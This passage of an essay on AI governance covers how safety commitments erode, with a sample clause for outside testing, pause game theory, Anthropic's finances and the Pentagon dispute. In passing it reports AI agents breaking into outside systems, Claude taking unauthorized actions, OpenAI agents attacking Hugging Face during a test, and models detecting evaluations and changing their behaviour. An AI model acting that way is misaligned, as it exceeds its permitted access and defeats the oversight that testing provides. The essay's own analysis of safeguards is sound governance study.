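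Presidents of Brazil, Argentina and Colombia later lifted their term limits by amendment, yet their constitutions count as survivors in the data. The gap between 70 and 13 percent is therefore weak evidence on whether easy amendment protects any particular limit. Anthropic's safety policy similarly stayed in place after its promise to pause was removed. Mexico's one-term limit, in force since 1917, did hold, which Elkins and his co-authors attribute to the great legitimacy of its constitution.

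Norway's constitution is Ginsburg and Melton's best example of how flexibility can help a constitution last. In *Norway's Enduring Constitution* (2014), they report that only 14 of more than 900 constitutions have reached the age of 100. Norway's is the second oldest still in force, and parliament has amended it 316 times. But the oldest, that of the United States, is notoriously hard to amend. In *Does the Constitutional Amendment Rule Matter at All?* (2014), they found that a country's habits of amendment predict constitutional change better than its formal rule does. A company that is used to rewriting its policy every few months may therefore keep doing so under a stricter procedure.

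A company can also replace its rules far more easily than a country can. It can withdraw one safety policy and publish another the same afternoon, so a clause that restricts amendments achieves little unless it also covers replacement. Some parts of a framework will need frequent correction, so it makes sense to entrench only the central duties. For example, a framework could let the company improve its test questions freely but make it hard to remove the requirement that outsiders do the testing.

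Precise wording also helps. Elkins and his co-authors note that a citizen who resists a ruler alone will probably suffer for nothing, while many who resist together may succeed. A written rule helps them act together by defining what counts as a violation. Employees face the same problem. If the rule specifies four weeks and the company launches after two, every engineer can see the breach and expect colleagues to see it too.

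### A sample clause for the four-week testing rule

An exception clause for the rule that outsiders must test each new model for four weeks might read:

1. An update counts as a new model if it adds an ability, weakens a safeguard or appears more dangerous on any hazard test. The company compares it with the last version that outsiders tested, using the same methods.
2. The safety officer on duty may restrict a model or take it offline at any time, without approval.
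3. The company may release a new model early only if a model already in use is seriously harming the public or is about to, the release is immediately needed to reduce that harm, and no step within the rule would protect the public as well. It may release the model only as widely as the emergency requires.
4. A competitor's conduct, a delivery date or a loss of revenue is not an emergency.
5. The safety officer on duty and an outside reviewer must both approve an early release in writing beforehand. No manager may decide in their place.
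6. The company must tell the regulator before the release if time allows, and otherwise within 24 hours. It must publish its reasons within seven days.
7. If outside testers have not completed the four weeks of tests within 28 days of an early release, the company must withdraw the model.
8. Any change that weakens this rule, or any policy that replaces it, needs the consent of an independent board of trustees and 90 days' public notice. It does not apply to models already in training. Stricter rules take effect immediately.
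9. The company may not dismiss, demote or reassign a safety officer or outside reviewer without the trustees' consent.

Suppose hospitals use a model to pick out urgent brain scans, and on a Friday night the company learns that the model has begun to miss strokes. The safety officer could take it offline, but patients would wait longer for a diagnosis. The next model does not have the fault and has completed two of its four weeks of tests. The officer and the reviewer could approve it for those hospitals that night. They could not approve it for the general public, even if the sales team wanted an early launch.

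The executives could try each of the five routes of override:

| Route | What they might try | What stops them | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amend | Cut four weeks to two | Trustees' consent, 90 days' notice, no effect on models in training | The trustees agree too readily |
| Waive | Call a lost contract an emergency | Excluded grounds and two approvals | The reviewer wants more work from the company |
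| Reinterpret | Call a new model an update | Comparison with the last version outsiders tested | The tests miss a new danger |
| Ignore | Launch and say nothing | Staff can recognise the breach | The clause sets no penalty |
| Replace | Dismiss an officer who refuses | Trustees' consent | The executives influence who becomes a trustee |

The first paragraph of the clause also deals with the small changes that can accumulate under section 50.59. Each new version is compared with the last one outsiders tested, so 20 minor updates count together. The drawback is more outside testing, and a company that improves its models every week might have to submit many harmless updates.

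The most serious gap is that executives could ignore the rule. If it were only company policy, they could launch early and pay no penalty. The company could make the rule more binding by putting it into a contract with a state attorney general, similar to OpenAI's memorandum with California but with a penalty larger than the company's gain from an early launch.

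## How competition and money wear commitments down

An operator may keep a safety rule this year and break it next year because the gain from breaking it has grown. For example, a rival may catch up, payments to suppliers may fall due, or a large customer may demand an exception. The people who enforce the rule also get used to results that once alarmed them. Policies, vetoes, trusts and statutes are all subject to these pressures because people have to apply them.

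### Two developers and a pause

Suppose two developers, A and B, must each decide whether to pause for six months. The table gives invented values for each outcome in billions of dollars, with A's first. These values already include the risk of a disaster that would hurt both companies.

| | B pauses | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | 30, 30 | 10, 40 |
| A continues | 40, 10 | 20, 20 |

Suppose two competitors, A and B, each choose whether to pause or continue. If B pauses, A gets 40 by continuing and 30 by pausing. If B continues, A gets 20 by continuing and 10 by pausing. A therefore does better by continuing in either case. B faces the same payoffs, so both continue and get 20 each, although they would have got 30 each if both had paused. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applied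 the term to AI developers in July, when their leaders were starting to agree that progress might have to slow but that no company could slow down alone.

Now suppose that a company must pay $15 billion if it continues while the other pauses:

| | B pauses | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | 30, 30 | 10, 25 |
| A continues | 25, 10 | 20, 20 |

A now does better by pausing if B pauses, but still does better by continuing if B continues. Each company would pause if it were sure the other would too. Let *q* be the probability A assigns to B pausing. Pausing is then worth 10 + 20*q* to A and continuing is worth 20 + 5*q*, so A pauses only if *q* is above two-thirds.

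A legislature could remove the need for trust by charging the $15 billion to any company that continued, whatever its rival did. If both companies continued, each would get $5 billion, but either could get $10 billion by pausing while the other continued. Pausing would be the better choice in every case.

### Promises that depend on rivals

In the first table, A's promise to pause if B does is not credible, because A gains $10 billion by breaking it once B has paused. In the second table, A would keep the promise, but a pause starts only if each company has good evidence about the other. Anthropic's policy has the same weakness. Since dropping its general promise to pause, the company has offered to match its competitors' precautions only when it has strong evidence that all of them have contained the risk.

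The idea of "pacing the frontier" is an attempt to produce that evidence. It comes from *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that 1,171 employees of AI companies had signed by July. The statement describes each company as under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" and asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing down. Fortune (2026) reported that the signatories included Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Anthropic had already written in June that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*.

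In September 2026, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* proposed a three-step plan. First, companies would admit embedded evaluators, who could check whether each company was keeping its commitments. Developers in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to admitting the evaluators. Mowshowitz concludes from Anthropic's prospectus that the company will take the other steps only if the whole industry does.

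This order makes sense given the second table, because evaluators at both companies would raise *q*. But they would not create the $15 billion penalty. Without a penalty, a company that learned its rival had paused would have every reason to continue.

Competitors who agree on a pause may also break the law. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, points out that a coordinated pause takes the form of an agreement between competitors to stop developing and releasing products. A court that saw it as a restriction of output would find it illegal without weighing its benefits. The legal risk depends on how the pause is designed. In *Coordinated Pausing*, Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed a narrow version. When a model fails a test for a dangerous ability, its developer stops work on it, other developers are told the result and stop work on similar models, and everyone resumes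 once they have met set safety thresholds. A pause required by statute would avoid much of the legal problem, since the companies would be obeying the government rather than one another.

Amodei now wants Congress to impose a waiting period, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before a company may use a much more capable model to improve later ones. The 14 days that Anthropic has adopted by itself is far shorter. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates what each measure would achieve:

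| Measure | Median delay to full automation of AI research | Median delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 60 to 90 days' wait | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |
| 14 days' wait for every new model | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

By the same modelling, Anthropic's six-week delay to its next pretraining run puts off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because the company's other research continues. Lifland thinks this is slightly too low and stresses that all the estimates are very uncertain. Even so, they suggest that Anthropic has so far chosen measures that barely weaken its competitive position, as the first table would lead us to expect. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) compares the offer to slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 85 while driving through thick fog near the Grand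 Canyon.

Competition can also favour caution. After AI agents broke into outside systems in the summer, OpenAI paused some of its work. Anthropic paused some training and stopped outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). Fortune (2026) wrote that the two companies seemed to be competing to look more attuned to safety, while trying not to slow down so much that they lost customers.

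Amodei calls competition over safety practices a race to the top. He asks recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and says those companies then become much more interested in those practices. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) objects that Anthropic has to stay near the front to have this influence, which makes its rivals hurry too. The method probably works best for practices that outsiders can see and that take little time.

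### A formal model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, is the best-known mathematical account of how competition erodes safety. In its model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a skill level and chooses a safety level, *s*, between 0 and 1. A team's speed is its skill minus its safety, and the fastest team wins. The winner causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. Each team values its own safe success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures the enmity between the teams.

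Suppose the teams know one another's skill and the leader, whose safety level is *s*, is ahead by *d*. To overtake, the runner-up must cut its own safety to just below *s* − *d*, so winning is worth about *s* − *d* to it. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − *e*) × *s*. The runner-up holds back if letting the leader win is worth at least as much as winning, which is true when *s* is no more than *d*/*e*. The leader therefore sets *s* to *d*/*e*, or chooses full safety if *d* is larger than *e*.

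With a lead of 0.2 and complete enmity (*e* = 1), the leader takes a fifth of full precautions and the chance of disaster is 80 percent. If the enmity halves, the chance of disaster falls to 60 percent. If the lead then shrinks to 0.05, with enmity still at half, the chance rises to 90 percent. The model therefore supports Amodei's fear of a close race.

More surprisingly, the teams take the most care when they know nobody's skill, including their own. A leader who knows a rival is close behind has a precise reason to cut safety, while a team that doesn't know where it stands gains less on average from each cut. Embedded evaluators may calm a company's rivals by publishing evidence about its precautions, but may speed them up by revealing how capable its unreleased models are.

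In the model, there is a single winner, the trade-off between speed and safety is fixed, and teams cannot make agreements. Later work relaxed these assumptions. Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield argued in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) that companies are more likely to cooperate when they trust each other, share the gains and the harms, and lose little if a rival cheats. Liability and customers' demand for safe products also give companies reasons to be careful that are missing from the race model.

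The Anh Han and colleagues, in *To Regulate or Not* (2020), simulated developers who copied whichever strategy had worked best. When the race was short, developers were careful without regulation if the risk to themselves was high enough. At intermediate levels of risk, each company still gained by cutting corners, although all would have been better off with more care. On this account, alarming incidents like those of summer 2026 could make developers more careful without any new law, provided they believe the next incident would hurt the company that caused it.

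### Fixed payments and revenue targets

Anthropic completed its listing on 20 November with gross proceeds of about $119.5 billion (Anthropic, 2026). The public offering brought in $93.5 billion, and seven technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, paid $26 billion for shares in a private sale. According to Zinner's *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026), Anthropic expects to keep about $117 billion after fees and payments to earlier shareholders.

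Anthropic has promised to spend much more than that. Its first prospectus, in October, listed roughly $800 billion in computing commitments. The final version put the total at $900.9 billion, with $70.7 billion due in the year from 30 September (EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Open 34% Above IPO Price as Prospectus Details Infrastructure Commitments* (2026)). At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic's revenue is about $67 billion a year, slightly less than that year's payments. The total is more than 13 years of revenue at that rate, so the contracts make sense only if the company keeps growing quickly.

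Fixed payments make a pause more expensive because a company owes them whether or not it pauses. Suppose a new model would bring in $3 billion in sales in a quarter and need $2 billion of computing. A company that rents computers by the week can stop renting them during a delay, so a quarter's delay costs it $1 billion. A company that has already committed to the $2 billion saves nothing by delaying, so it loses the full $3 billion. In the earlier formula, its contracts have tripled *G*, the gain from breaking a promise to wait.

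Some of Anthropic's funding also depends on how it performs. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) found that Google could tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets. With such targets, a small shortfall in revenue can cost a company a large sum in funding. For example, if a lender will advance $10 billion once quarterly revenue reaches $20 billion, and a company is on course for $20.5 billion, a safety delay that costs $1 billion in sales also costs it the advance.

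Anthropic blacked out the targets in the published contracts, so investors cannot tell whether a particular delay would trigger such a loss. Less money is now at risk. Zinner reports that Google bought about $10 billion of shares at the listing, which counted towards the amount it had promised and left $10 billion available under conditions.

Broadcom, which leases chips to Anthropic, has agreed to accept up to $42 billion in notes in place of rent. The notes carry 9 percent interest, or 13 percent if Anthropic issues them during what the contract calls a breach period. The higher rate would add $400 million a year in interest on $10 billion of notes. This gives a company close to a breach period another reason to keep revenue coming in. Zinner cautions, however, that these rights do not show that any supplier has used them to press Anthropic, and the suppliers' new shares carry no general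 vote.

### Why Anthropic can still afford a pause

Anthropic also has an unusual amount of cash. Mowshowitz counted $131 billion on hand in October, and the listing added about $117 billion. Together these would cover payments of $70.7 billion a year for three and a half years with no revenue, leaving aside salaries and other costs. A 90-day delay to one model, which Sharma asks boards to consider, would be expensive but not come close to bankrupting the company.

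Some of the commitments are also easier to get out of than the total suggests. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* describes an agreement under which Anthropic pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing until May 2029. Either side can cancel with 90 days' notice, so Anthropic could leave after paying about $3.75 billion.

Impatient shareholders also cannot force out the founders or the trust's directors, and Rijo notes that two charities have irrevocably given Amodei the votes on their shares. Investors did not obviously object to the recent delay. The share price rose about 8 percent to $98.85 in early trading after the announcement, according to Reuters figures cited in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’* (Parekh, 2026). One morning's trading is weak evidence, and buyers may have noticed how short the delay was.

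These arguments show that Anthropic can afford to stop for months, but not that it can afford to stop growing, since its cash is only a little over a quarter of its commitments. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as saying that the core of the business is using AI to improve AI, and that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it fails at this. If that is right, the company can absorb the cost of a brief halt to releases, but a long halt to automated research would undermine the plan it has sold to investors. Founder control does not remove this problem, because it allows the founders to accept the loss without requiring them to.

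### How organisations drift

A rule can weaken without anyone deciding to abandon it. The Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen explained how in *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society* (1997). He pictured work between three boundaries. Beyond the first the company goes bankrupt, beyond the second the staff have more work than they can bear, and beyond the third an accident happens. Managers push for lower costs and workers look for easier methods, and both move the work towards the accident boundary, which is hard to see until someone crosses it.

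Rasmussen drew on studies of major accidents, including the loss of the *Herald of Free Enterprise*. This ferry left Zeebrugge in Belgium on 6 March 1987 with its bow doors open and capsized within minutes, killing 193 people. The crewman who should have shut the doors was asleep, and the officer responsible for checking had gone to another post. The bridge had no light to show whether the doors were shut, although captains had asked the company for one. The bow was also low in the water because the ship had taken on extra ballast so that the port's loading ramp could reach the upper car deck. People responsible for the ship, the port and the timetable had each made choices that suited their own task, and none of them could see how the choices combined.

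The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied the same problem inside NASA in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). The space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven, after rubber seals in a booster rocket failed in cold weather. Vaughan read NASA's engineering records and the investigators' interviews and concluded that managers had mostly followed the safety rules, although she had expected to find that they broke them to keep to the schedule.

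Their idea of acceptable damage had changed. Hot gas was not supposed to erode the seals, but engineers found erosion after the second shuttle flight, in November 1981. They analysed it and judged that the seals had enough margin, and the shuttle flew again. When worse damage appeared, they compared it with the damage they had already accepted. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. On the evening before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, advised against flying below 53 degrees Fahrenheit, the temperature of the coldest launch until then. NASA's managers challenged their evidence, and Thiokol's managers overruled the engineers.

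Both accounts start from disasters and look back, which makes every earlier compromise look like a warning. Many organisations relax a rule because experience has shown it was too strict, and no harm follows. But the same pattern appears in the acid deposits that inspectors overlooked at Davis-Besse and in the warnings about the 737 MAX that stayed inside Boeing.

An AI developer could drift in the same way. Suppose outside testers need four weeks and a company accepts their report after 26 days because only minor checks remain. Nothing goes wrong, so it accepts the next report after 24 days. If it cuts two more days each time, the testing period halves after seven launches, though no single decision looks reckless. The danger may be harder to notice than damage to a seal. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, observes that recent models can detect an evaluation and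 change their behaviour, so reassuring test results may mean little. To resist drift, a company needs someone outside the launch team to compare each decision with the original rule rather than the last exception.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The presidential commission that investigated *Challenger* concluded that Thiokol's managers had reversed their advice not to launch in order to accommodate a major customer, NASA. A government that buys AI can exert similar pressure, and it has legal powers that other customers lack.

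In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a contract worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms prohibited using its model Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that select and attack targets without human control. Early in 2026 the Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude for all lawful purposes. It said it did not intend to use Claude for either prohibited purpose, but that the law and military commanders, not a supplier, should set the limits. Anthropic replied that current models were too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons and that surveillance law had not caught up with what AI could do.

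Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 27 February to agree. He threatened to use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry, or to declare Anthropic a risk to the military supply chain. Amodei pointed out that the threats contradicted each other, since one treated Claude as essential to national security and the other as a danger to it. Anthropic refused. President Trump then told federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation, which the government had previously used against companies with links to foreign adversaries.

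The designation threatened far more than the $200 million contract, a sum Anthropic now earns in little more than a day. Hegseth said that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic. Anthropic maintained that the law covered only the use of Claude in defence contracts. Even if Anthropic was right, a large manufacturer might drop Claude altogether to avoid running one system for defence work and another for everything else.

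Anthropic sued in two courts in March because the government had relied on two statutes. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked Trump's order and one version of the designation, finding that the government had probably retaliated against the company for its public criticism. In April a federal appeals court in Washington declined to suspend the other version while it considered the case. Other agencies could therefore use Claude, but the Pentagon could still exclude it from contracts. The company and the administration have since cooperated on other matters, and Anthropic signed the White House accord in September. But a month later its prospectus still listed the Pentagon among the risks to investors, according to *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026).

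Anthropic kept its two limits despite serious commercial risk, which is some of the best evidence that a company will honour a self-imposed rule under pressure. But the limits did not determine what the Pentagon could do with AI. On the night of the deadline, OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon. Sam Altman said it reflected similar principles, though OpenAI accepted the phrase "all lawful purposes" that Anthropic had rejected. Only a law would bind every supplier, because a customer can get round one company's rule by going to another.

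A democratic argument also supports the Pentagon, because voters can remove a president but not the founders of Anthropic. This argument is weaker if the government punishes a supplier for declining a contract, since the government could have bought from someone else.

### What staff can and cannot prevent

Employees often notice that a rule is weakening before anyone outside the company does. More than a thousand of them signed *Pacing the Frontier*, so concern about the speed of progress extends beyond a few dissenters. The statement is weak evidence of conflict within the companies, because some of their leaders also signed it and it is a request to the government, not to the employers.

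Suppose staff find a new model hard to contain in internal tests, and the company responds by restricting it to internal use. The model could still do harm, as OpenAI's agents did when they attacked Hugging Face during a test. A veto that covers only releases would not address the staff's concern.

Staff can refuse to work on a project, report a breach to a regulator, speak publicly or resign. They are most effective when they act together. In 2023, OpenAI's employees helped restore Altman as chief executive by threatening to leave. They sided with the chief executive against the board, so staff pressure is not a dependable safeguard. At Anthropic, employees also hold shares with votes on a few matters. Rijo reports that they lose these if they join a competitor.

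None of this lets them stop a launch by themselves. An engineer may see only part of the evidence, and one who resigns in protest leaves the decision to colleagues who are less worried. Their bargaining power also depends on the company needing them. If its models could do all of its researchers' work, a possibility that Anthropic's threshold for automated research covers, the company could carry on after a mass resignation, without the people most likely to object.
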